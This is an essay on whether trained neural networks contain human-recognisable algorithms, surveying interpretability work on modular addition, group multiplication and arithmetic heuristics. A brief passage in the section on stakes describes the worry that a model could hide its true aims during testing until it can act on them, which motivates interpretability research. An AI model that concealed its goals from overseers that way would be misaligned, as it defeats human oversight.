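# Do trained neural networks learn recognisable algorithms? Uninterpretable computation and the worth of negative interpretability results

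## What it means to look for an algorithm inside a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers. Engineers write the code that combines these numbers, but an automatic procedure called training sets their values, adjusting them a little at a time until the program does well on a large set of examples. The finished program may translate French or predict how a protein folds, but nobody has written down the steps it follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by working out those computational steps.

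Looking for an algorithm inside a trained network means looking for a procedure with stated steps that a person would recognise. People in the field often assume that there is one to find, but a network might instead get its answers by combining many rough rules, by staying close to examples it has memorised, or by some process that has no short description. Which of these is true affects how much anyone should expect of interpretability, and what to conclude when researchers search for an algorithm and find none.

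### The parts of a network

Training adjusts numbers called the network's weights, or parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. A network combines each input with its weights to produce many intermediate values, called activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change.

A neuron performs one small step in this computation. It multiplies each of several incoming numbers by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces any negative total with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 4 and −1, the total is 5, so such a neuron outputs 5. With weights 1 and −1, the total is −1, so it outputs 0. Without the cut-off at zero or something like it, any stack of neurons would reduce to a single round of weighted sums. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works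 on the output of earlier ones. A layer of a thousand neurons produces a thousand outputs, called activations, which mathematicians treat as a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. This is why researchers often write about "directions" in "activation space".

Most current language models use a design called the transformer. The program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. Attention layers then move information between positions in the text. In "the cat slept because it was tired", an attention layer can bring information from the position of "cat" to the position of "it". Layers of ordinary neurons alternate with the attention layers and work on each position separately.

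Each position also has a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this total and adds its output back. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on an early paper in the field, gives the algebra. If x is the list of numbers before a layer, the list afterwards is x + layer(x). Much later layers can therefore use what an early layer added, unless something in between cancels it, so the steps of a computation need not be in adjacent layers.

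### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. In his introductory talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives the standard example, in which the activations for "king" are roughly the direction for "male" plus the direction for "royalty". This definition is good enough to work with, though Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in their long review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that nobody has a satisfying formal one.

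Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one feature, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, responding to several apparently unrelated things. Nanda mentions one that responds to poetry and to card games. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. On a sheet of paper, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap and interfere with the others. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions need only be nearly perpendicular. Most features are also absent from most inputs (few sentences concern royalty, for example), so the interference does limited damage. Researchers still dispute whether superposition is literally true or just a useful picture.

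If it is true, looking at neurons one at a time won't work, and researchers need some way to separate the overlapping directions. The best-known attempt is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network with two layers. The first layer turns a set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, and the second turns that list back into the original activations. Training pushes nearly all the numbers in the long list to zero, so the autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Training does not select for entries that make sense to people. As Nanda explains, the hope is that some of the sparse descriptions it finds will also be meaningful.

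A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say performs one task. Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that circuits form during training, without engineers designing them, and can cut across the units that the engineers did specify. For example, a curve-detecting circuit that researchers described in an image classifier spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters.

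Researchers intervene on a network to test whether a feature causes a behaviour, since a feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it. They remove an internal activation (ablation) or replace it with the corresponding activation from another input (patching), then see how the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher could copy one activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Rome", that activation carried information that affects which city the model names, but it would still be unclear how the rest of the network uses it.

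### Three questions about one network

*The Philosophy and the Approach*, David Marr's 1982 chapter on how to study vision, distinguishes three levels of explaining how something works, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The level of computational theory covers what the register computes and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect from a bill: the order of the items shouldn't change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The level of representation and algorithm covers the procedure for adding, which is usually to work with decimal digits, start from the right and carry. The level of hardware implementation covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as wheels or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register with very different hardware.

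Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, with a wide choice at each. Sorting, an example from QRI's wiki page *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, shows how wide that choice is. The function is to take an unsorted list and return it in order, so 5, 2, 8, 1 becomes 1, 2, 5, 8.

- Selection sort finds the smallest number, swaps it into first place, and repeats this on the rest. After one swap the list reads 1, 2, 8, 5.
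- Insertion sort goes through the list and moves each number back to its place among those already in order. After its first move the list reads 2, 5, 8, 1.
- Merge sort puts short stretches in order and then combines them. After the pairs are in order the list reads 2, 5, 1, 8.

All three finish with 1, 2, 5, 8, and no test of their final answers could tell them apart. Their intermediate lists differ, though, and so do their running times. For a thousand numbers, selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 10,000. A program could also store the sorted versions of all 10,000 possible lists of four digits and look up the answer, but it would fail on lists of five.

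People who study networks are in much the same position. They can measure the function from outside, but for the procedure they need the intermediate states, or at least the pattern of mistakes. (Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when someone pushes them to their limits.)

Some procedures only approximate the function. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A person could calculate every expected value exactly, imagine a few possible outcomes and average them, or use a shortcut and pick the option that pays most in the most likely case. Suppose option A pays 10 with a 60 per cent chance and otherwise nothing, while option B pays 8 with the same 60 per cent chance and otherwise 5. The shortcut picks A, because 10 is more than 8. The exact calculation picks B, which is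 worth 6.8 on average, against 6 for A. The two methods would agree on many other choices, and an observer who saw only those might wrongly conclude that the person had calculated the expected values.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's three levels to AI. For a language model, the first level concerns the training objective, predicting the next token. The second concerns the representations and processes the model uses, which they suggest inferring from evidence such as systematic errors. The third concerns the model's parts, and they put patching and sparse autoencoders there. This is a little awkward for interpretability, because the hypothesis that networks contain recognisable algorithms is about the second level, while many of the field's favourite tools work on the third. Marr himself urged extreme caution about inferring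 algorithms from recordings of neurons. Ku and colleagues add that procedure and parts are not clearly separate in neural networks, so an explanation may have to cover both.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), mixing up the levels has caused much of the confusion over whether different networks learn the same solution to modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

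### The hypothesis and its rival

In his 2024 talk, Nanda gave the field's core hypothesis as "models learn human-comprehensible algorithms", and added that they have "no incentive to make this legible to us". "Incentive" is a figure of speech. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so a procedure that helps with prediction can form in the weights in any arrangement that works, however scrambled. Nanda compares the researcher's job to working back from a compiled program, the machine code that a computer runs, to source code that a programmer could read. The comparison explains the work well, but it assumes the disputed point, that there is something like source code to recover, even though nobody wrote any for the network.

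The belief is still current. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe it as the core of the approach and list three informal assumptions behind it: activations encode the variables of an internal computation, successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and the circuits together implement algorithms that people can describe at some level. The third assumption could be false even if the first two are true. Simon and colleagues also note that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", which makes it hard to say exactly what it would take for the belief to be right.

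The rival view is that networks mostly interpolate or combine partial rules. Interpolation means getting new cases right because they lie close to memorised ones, without computing the rule that generated the data. A network that had memorised the squares of 3 and 3.2 (9 and 10.24) could average them to estimate the square of 3.1 as 9.62, close to the true value of 9.61. It would seem able to square numbers, but it would fail on 50. A partial rule, or heuristic, favours some answers on some inputs and gives the right result only in combination with other heuristics. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised elephants by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such clues are useful evidence, but most people would not call a weighted list of ten thousand of them an algorithm.

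Kästner and Crook use "mechanism" as biologists do, for components whose organised activities produce a behaviour. That organisation need not be familiar or short, so both sides of the debate can agree that every trained network has a mechanism. They disagree about whether a person could write it down as a procedure, with steps and variables that the network's internal states follow.

There are decent reasons to doubt that trained networks learn recognisable algorithms. Simon and colleagues ask the reader to try writing a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values. Nobody can do this well, which they say is why people invented deep learning. If a short procedure could do the task, engineers might have written it themselves. Ku and colleagues describe a similar doubt in psychology, where advocates of neural networks as models of the mind have argued that many aspects of human behaviour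 may have no functional explanation.

Kästner and Crook address several such worries: that large models are too complex, that people lack the concepts to describe them, and that networks don't divide into parts with separate roles. They answer that patterns recur within a network, which reduces its effective complexity, and that scientists routinely invent concepts when they need them. They regard divisibility as a matter of degree, which researchers can determine by trying to divide the network. These replies seem to me fair grounds for attempting the work, but they don't establish how often it will reveal a recognisable algorithm.

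<!-- Correction to the last sentence above, which contains a slip: it should read "These replies are good grounds for attempting the work, but they leave open how often the attempt will end in a recognisable algorithm." -->

Few people hold either view in pure form. Nanda said in the same talk that he also expects models to learn "an enormous stack of heuristics that correlate with the right answer". He thinks much depends on how much a researcher wants to explain. Accounting for 99.9 per cent of a model's performance will probably mean dealing with a long tail of oddities, but a researcher who wants the main reason for one output can often find something to reason about.

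### What each side has at stake

Nanda's main reason for looking inside networks is safety. A model that behaves well under testing might share its developers' aims, or it might be hiding different aims until it can act on them, and he argues that nobody could tell which without some way to examine its internal reasoning. Kästner and Crook argue more broadly that engineers can't test a system on every possible input, so they need to know how it works to anticipate what it will do on new ones. Sharkey and colleagues also hope to extract knowledge that people lack, for instance from networks that predict protein structure better than any human can. All of this is much easier if people can follow the network's computation.

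If the rival view is right, a neat account of a network could be worse than none, because it would explain only the orderly part of the behaviour and give false reassurance about the rest. Developers would have to rely more on testing, or on methods that don't depend on a readable procedure. An audience member asked Nanda why deception or goal-seeking should appear in the orderly part of a model rather than the messy remainder. He answered that the more important something is to a model's performance, the more dedicated circuitry it is likely to get, but he called this an intuition that no one had tested.

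The answer matters more to some researchers than to others. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory science of networks, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. The pragmatists can accept a good deal of messiness in how networks compute, as long as their interventions work.

Both camps produce negative results, which are studies that looked for a mechanism, or for a benefit from an interpretability method, and did not find it. These two kinds of result bear on different claims, because an interpretability method may fail to help engineers with a network that contains a clear algorithm, or help them with one that doesn't.

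Even a failed search for a mechanism is hard to interpret. When the researcher Lauro Langosco asked Nanda whether he had tried to falsify the core hypothesis, Nanda replied that this is really hard because a failure might only be a "skill issue". His example was his own team's unsuccessful project on how models recall facts. The team had blamed superposition, and he thought sparse autoencoders might yet get further. That explanation is reasonable for one project, but if researchers can give it for every project, no failure will ever count against the hypothesis. A failed search is informative only when there is some estimate of how likely it was to succeed if the mechanism existed.

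## What counts as a recognisable algorithm: networks that do modular addition

Researchers have studied networks that do modular addition more closely than almost any others. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 modulo 12. The task suits the search for an algorithm unusually well because mathematicians understand it completely and researchers can run a small network on every possible input. Several groups have found procedures in these networks that a person can follow, but they disagree about whether these are one algorithm or several.

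### The Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the test pairs, so it had only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

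By then the weights carried out a procedure that later papers call the Clock. For 5 + 9 modulo 12 it goes like this:

1. Place each number on a circle, with 30° between neighbours. 5 goes to 150° and 9 goes to 270°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°.
3. Read off the number at 60°, which is 2.

The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. It computes the coordinates of the sum with a formula from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar one for the sine. For 150° and 270°, the formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the computed sum. In this example, the answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, gets −1.

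With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are so close together that the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, so a little noise could rank the wrong one first. The network avoids this problem by using several circles, each with its own frequency. At frequency k, consecutive numbers lie k places apart, so neighbours on one circle are usually well separated on another. Nanda and colleagues found five important frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the number next to it about −2.

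The evidence for this account is good. A sum of cosines at the five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with that sum reduced the network's error. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, whereas removing all the others improved it slightly. They also found that the Clock formed gradually during training, while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers.

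### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply, because its formulas contain products such as cos x cos y. Attention layers can multiply because the amount of information they move from one input can depend on the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value, so that it could only add its inputs. Both kinds learned the task perfectly.

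The networks with constant attention used a different method, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza because it works inside the circle instead of along its edge. It starts from the same two points, at 150° and 270° for 5 + 9 modulo 12, but averages them. The midpoint lies at 210°, 0.5 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, which is again the angle for 2. The midpoint always lies either at half the sum of the two angles or directly opposite, and doubling gives the right answer either way.

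Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of neurons can easily compute an absolute value. With t = 210°, this approximation and its counterpart for the sine give an angle of about 63°, still much nearer to 2 than to any other number. (The circuits they found in trained networks were more complicated versions of this.)

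The Pizza's weakness is that the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the inputs get further apart. Its distance from the centre is |cos(θ/2)|, where θ is the angle between the inputs, and every score shrinks by the same factor. At 120° apart, as in the example, half the signal is left. At 180° apart, none is left. For instance, 4 + 10 should give 2 and 5 + 11 should give 4, but both pairs average to the centre, so later steps receive the same midpoint for both and cannot produce different answers. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but two numbers 29 apart come close, and their signal falls to about 3 per cent.

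Other frequencies make up for the weak signal. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between the two inputs, so the pair that was almost opposite becomes almost adjacent, and its signal returns to over 99 per cent. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of a Pizza network's circles. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle, 91.4 per cent with three and 100 per cent with six.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the Pizza and Clock methods apart. The Pizza treats both inputs alike, so a small change to either one should affect the scores in the same way. The match was 99 per cent in their typical Pizza network and 33 per cent in their typical Clock network. The Pizza's score for the right answer should also depend on how far apart the inputs are. The index for this was 0.17 in the Pizza network and 0.85 in the Clock network, where lower values mean stronger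 dependence. As they increased attention from constant to ordinary, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock.

Many networks fitted neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others used a line or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. Their cut-off for a clean circle was strict, and plotting waves of different frequencies against each other can produce similar looping curves, so some of these networks may be less unusual than they look. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that the two algorithms cover everything training can produce.

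### How the neurons double the angle

Zhong and colleagues had fed in every input and established from the outputs that the layer of ordinary neurons (the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron) doubles the angle. This confirmed what the layer does but did not explain how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found an explanation in the weights.

Each neuron in the layer responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in one direction, and it raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. Suppose there were only twelve neurons, with preferred directions 30° apart. For 5 + 9, the midpoint is at 210°. The neuron at 210° outputs 0.5 and pushes towards 60°. Those at 180° and 240° output 0.43 and push towards 0° and 120°, while those at 150° and 270° output 0.25 and push towards 300° and 180°. The other seven output nothing. The sideways parts of these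 pushes cancel in pairs, so the total points at exactly 60°.

Real networks have hundreds of neurons with less regular spacing, so the cancellation is only approximate. Yip and colleagues describe the layer as doing numerical integration, which means estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons the sum would become an integral:

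∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is the frequency in angular units, and s is k(a + b)/2, the direction of the midpoint. ReLU is the neurons' activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, φ sets a neuron's preferred direction, and the integral runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the Clock's score for c.

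The formula predicts that the angle in a neuron's output weights is twice the angle in its input weights, and this held almost exactly in the main network. Yip and colleagues checked the pattern in another 150 transformers. They also used it to bound the layer's error without running the layer on every input, which would be hard if the account were wrong.

Their paper also explains why a Pizza network's final scores can look more like the Clock's than the Pizza formula allows. Many neurons also carry a weaker frequency at double their main one, which strengthens the signal for nearly opposite inputs, where the Pizza is weak. A network can therefore average and double like a Pizza and still produce scores like a Clock's, so the two methods are harder to tell apart than the 2023 measurements suggested.

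*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a similar structure in plain two-layer networks without attention. Each neuron settles on one frequency, and the neurons that share a frequency spread their angles symmetrically, which cancels the noise. *Assign and Add* (2026) finds the same structure as part of a bigger computation, in a network trained on a larger arithmetic task. The responses of one neuron in that network almost exactly match the theoretical pattern for frequency 11.

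### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

All these accounts describe what happens at one frequency and then add the frequencies together. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the combination as the algorithm and compares it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation with a large modulus into independent calculations with smaller moduli, provided that no two of the smaller moduli share a factor.

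Because 91 = 7 × 13, 58 + 70 modulo 91 can be found from remainders modulo 7 and 13. Modulo 7, the inputs are 2 and 0, so the answer must leave remainder 2. Modulo 13, they are 6 and 5, so it must leave remainder 11. The numbers below 91 that leave remainder 11 on division by 13 are 11, 24, 37, 50, 63, 76 and 89, and only 37 of these leaves remainder 2 on division by 7. Ordinary addition gives the same answer, since 58 + 70 = 128 = 91 + 37.

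Each list is a coset, a set of numbers separated by a fixed step that divides the modulus. A neuron with frequency 13 can pick out a coset exactly, because its wave repeats every 7 numbers and so has the same value at 2, 9, 16 and the rest. But most frequencies don't divide 91, and a prime modulus such as 113 has no useful divisors, so the theorem in its exact form can't explain how those networks work.

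The paper's solution is the approximate coset, a set of numbers to which a neuron responds almost equally. Suppose a neuron has frequency 12 and its peak is at 37. Each step of 38 moves its wave forward by the smallest possible amount, because 12 × 38 = 456, which is 1 more than 5 × 91. So the numbers closest to 37 on the wave are 75 and 90 (one step either way), followed by 22 and 52. Formally, an approximate coset is any run of numbers c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d, where d is the step for that frequency, and k₁ and k₂ set how far the run extends. At frequency 12, the answer 75 scores 0.998, almost as much as 37. At frequency 20, 75 is 127° away from 37 and scores −0.60. A few overlapping sets of this kind single out 37, much as the two exact lists did.

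How many frequencies are enough? The paper proves that the number need only grow with the logarithm of the modulus n, written O(log n). If a network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The right answer's score is m, so δ is its lead as a share of that score. A 90 per cent chance of a lead of one tenth requires six frequencies when n = 91 and nine when n = 9,100.

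The trained networks fit this well. In Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n over several orders of magnitude, for both prime and composite moduli. Over a wide range of training settings, the researchers could replace the first layer's neurons with simple waves without losing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings were an exception to the logarithmic growth. They learned about n/2 frequencies, and the paper does not explain why adding either depth or trainable embeddings reduces the count so much.

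The theorem that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets is weaker than it first appears. The definition of an approximate coset is so broad that any simple wave meets it, as noted in the paper's proof. The neuron in the example above has a positive output for 45 of the 91 numbers. The real evidence is therefore that the neurons are waves and that there are few frequencies. "Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem" is a helpful name for how those waves combine, but the Clock's description already included a sum over several frequencies.

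### Are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the 2023 distinction was a mistake. They studied all the first-layer neurons at one frequency together, rather than one at a time, and looked at the shape their combined activity traces over every pair of inputs. The shape should be a circle for a true Clock, since pairs with the same sum should land on the same point, and a filled disc for a Pizza, made up of all the midpoints.

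They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and both gave discs. The Clock network's neurons were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of a Pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable on this measure.

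Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues base their mathematical argument on each neuron's two phases, the shifts that determine where its wave peaks for each input. If the phases are equal, the shape must be a disc. If they are independent, it is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, as in the networks that received the two inputs side by side instead of added together. A disc is a flattened torus, so they place all the networks in one family. A pure Clock can't arise under these conditions, and they conclude that it doesn't occur naturally.

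This is strong evidence that the first layer of neurons receives much the same information in both kinds of network, but it doesn't show that the networks are the same in every way that matters. The two 2023 networks differed a good deal in how their scores responded to the inputs, and Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by its output pattern because the underlying circuits varied. The networks share one algorithm if algorithms are defined by the shape of their intermediate states, but may count as using two if the definition depends on how scores respond to inputs.

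### The dispute over group multiplication

Researchers have had a similar argument at the same time about a harder task. A mathematical group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. The rotations of a clock face form a group, and combining them is modular addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, called S₅, in which the order of the operations matters. A network trained on S₅ receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

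*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks trained to combine members of a group do so with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix, here a square grid of numbers, to each member of the group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. An irreducible representation can't be split into smaller ones. According to the paper, the network looks up the matrices for inputs a and b, multiplies them, and tests each possible answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes c. If c is right, the final matrix leaves everything in place. The network detects this from the matrix's trace, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. For the 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange five objects, the trace is the number of objects left in place, so it is 5 when c is right and at most 3 otherwise. For rotations, this procedure becomes the Clock.

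Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the 120 output scores of a network trained on the group S₅. They also trained networks on other groups, and found that different random starting points led to different representations. They concluded that networks share a general method (weak universality) but not the particular circuits (strong universality).

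Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that sorted rearrangements into cosets, such as all those that move an object from position 1 to position 5. They found no sign that the neurons multiplied matrices, apart from the trivial case where the matrix is a single number.

A neuron can check whether two rearrangements combined move the object in position 1 to position 5 by adding two numbers. The first number depends on where the first rearrangement sends the object in position 1, with values such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for positions 1 to 5. The second depends on which position the second rearrangement moves to position 5, using the same values with the signs reversed. If the first sends the object to position 2 and the second moves position 2 to position 5, the numbers are 2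 and −2, which add to zero. The total is zero only if the combined rearrangement moves 1 to 5. Neurons output zero when the total is negative, so the network also needs neurons with the opposite signs to detect those totals. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, identify the combined rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅, and in 126 of them they could remove every neuron that lacked the coset pattern without losing accuracy. When they replaced the neurons' cut-off with an absolute value, which keeps the information in negative totals, the networks' error fell sharply. The coset account predicts this surprising improvement, and they argue that the matrix account does not. Most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts, which they took as a warning that an interpretation can easily go wrong even on a small, well-understood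 problem.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The main representation in the S₅ networks uses four-dimensional matrices that rearrange five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron's input weight for each rearrangement depends only on where that rearrangement sends one particular vector, so all rearrangements that send it to the same place get the same weight. This is the coset pattern. The weights also come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had seen. Wu and colleagues proved that any set of input weights with both properties must have this form.

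The new account also explains why networks in the earlier data learned one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations of this kind much more often than the other. The common one needs a set of five vectors and at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

To check the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. A similar program built on the coset account alone guaranteed nothing for any of them, although Wu and colleagues note that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. They claim to understand roughly half of their networks, but all 100 showed both the representation pattern and the coset pattern, so a researcher who had stopped at either would have thought every network was explained.

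More recent work examines why training produces these structures. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes how training on a generalised form of modular addition reduces each neuron's weights to a single frequency. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, notes that researchers still find out which representations a network has learned only by examining it after training.

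### Sameness depends on the level of description

Both disputes arise because whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. Imagine one network that adds modulo 59 with ordinary attention and frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and another that uses constant attention and frequencies 5, 12 and 20. They compute the same function, and both do it by turning numbers into angles and adding up scores from a few frequencies, so at that level they share an algorithm. In more detail, one might multiply its inputs while the other averages them and doubles the angle. Their frequencies also differ, and according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, these depend on a network's random starting weights.

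If two people write merge sort but store the list differently in memory, most programmers would still say they wrote the same algorithm. Researchers have no equally settled convention for when two networks use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* claims universality at the level of the whole network, while Zhong and colleagues drew their distinction at the level of a single frequency, so both claims could be true.

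Any two successful networks match under a broad enough description, such as "returns the right sum". A claim that networks share an algorithm is therefore useful only if it states its level of description and rules out some possible result. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem does this by predicting how the number of frequencies grows. Finer details can matter too, because *Math for AI safety* points out that two networks with equally low training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each one learned, and in group multiplication that comes down to the choice of representations.

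These networks contain recognisable algorithms by any reasonable standard, because a person can write down the steps and the internal states follow them closely. But recognising the algorithms took work at several levels, and some of the descriptions were new. For example, it would be hard to guess from a clock face that a layer of neurons doubles angles by estimating an integral, though the idea is easy to follow once explained.

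### Comparing networks without an interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to assess whether two models share an interpretation without first stating what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They use "interpretation" instead of "algorithm" because, they argue, defining sameness without choosing a level of abstraction leads to absurd results.

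In practice, they make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, so the variants should keep the original's interpretation. They then check whether a variant's internal activations resemble those of its original more than those of the other model. The score, which they call congruity, is near 1 if the variants are no closer to their original than to the other model, and 0 if they are always closer to their original.

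Sun and Toneva first tested this method on models whose procedures they knew. They designed six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the procedures sort the list and two look for duplicates. Models with the same procedure had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting models and duplicate-finding models, so the method also detected degrees of similarity.

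They then compared two older families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of completing sentences such as "When Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann". Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, but two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

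If the method holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one that shares its interpretation. The method still depends on some interpretability work, because researchers have to know which components are irrelevant before altering them. It also compares activations by how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other, so it could fail to match two models that carry out the same steps in different forms. A high score doesn't guarantee that a person could understand the shared interpretation, since two models that shared a procedure nobody could write down would also score highly.

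## Heuristics and parallel methods: mechanisms that are not textbook algorithms

The networks that learned modular addition were trained only on that task, whereas a language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers disagree about whether what it learns should count as an algorithm. Much of the evidence points to something between an algorithm and a table of memorised answers.

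### Between an algorithm and a lookup table

Suppose someone trains a network to add pairs of numbers below 100 but leaves a few pairs out. They then test it on 47 + 38, one of the missing pairs, and on 347 + 285, which is far outside the training range.

If the network had only memorised its examples, it would have no entry for either sum and could only guess. A network that interpolated could answer 47 + 38 by averaging the answers to 46 + 38 and 48 + 38 (84 and 86) to get 85. But the largest answer in its training data is 198, so it would have no examples near 347 + 285 = 632 to average.

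A network that used heuristics might have one rule that favours answers ending in 5 when the inputs end in 7 and 8, and another that favours answers from 80 to 90 when the inputs are near 50 and 40. Together, these rules pick out 85 as the answer to 47 + 38. For 347 + 285, a rule about last digits could still favour answers ending in 2, but no rule about size would cover the 600s, so the network might get only the last digit right. Column addition, the method children learn at school, would get both sums right by the same steps.

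An algorithm inside a network can also fail outside the training range. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it produces a token. A network that has learned the Clock for numbers below 113 has no angle for 500, because it never learned one. The kind of mistake a network makes is often more informative than the fact that it fails.

### A bag of heuristics

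*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models that are now old: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and covered all four basic operations. Each number was small enough to be a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer at once.

To find the parts that mattered, they patched in activations from unrelated prompts such as "21 + 17 =", one component at a time. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operation to the last position. MLP layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. The circuit kept an average of 96 per cent of the model's performance, a measure called faithfulness, when average activations replaced everything else.

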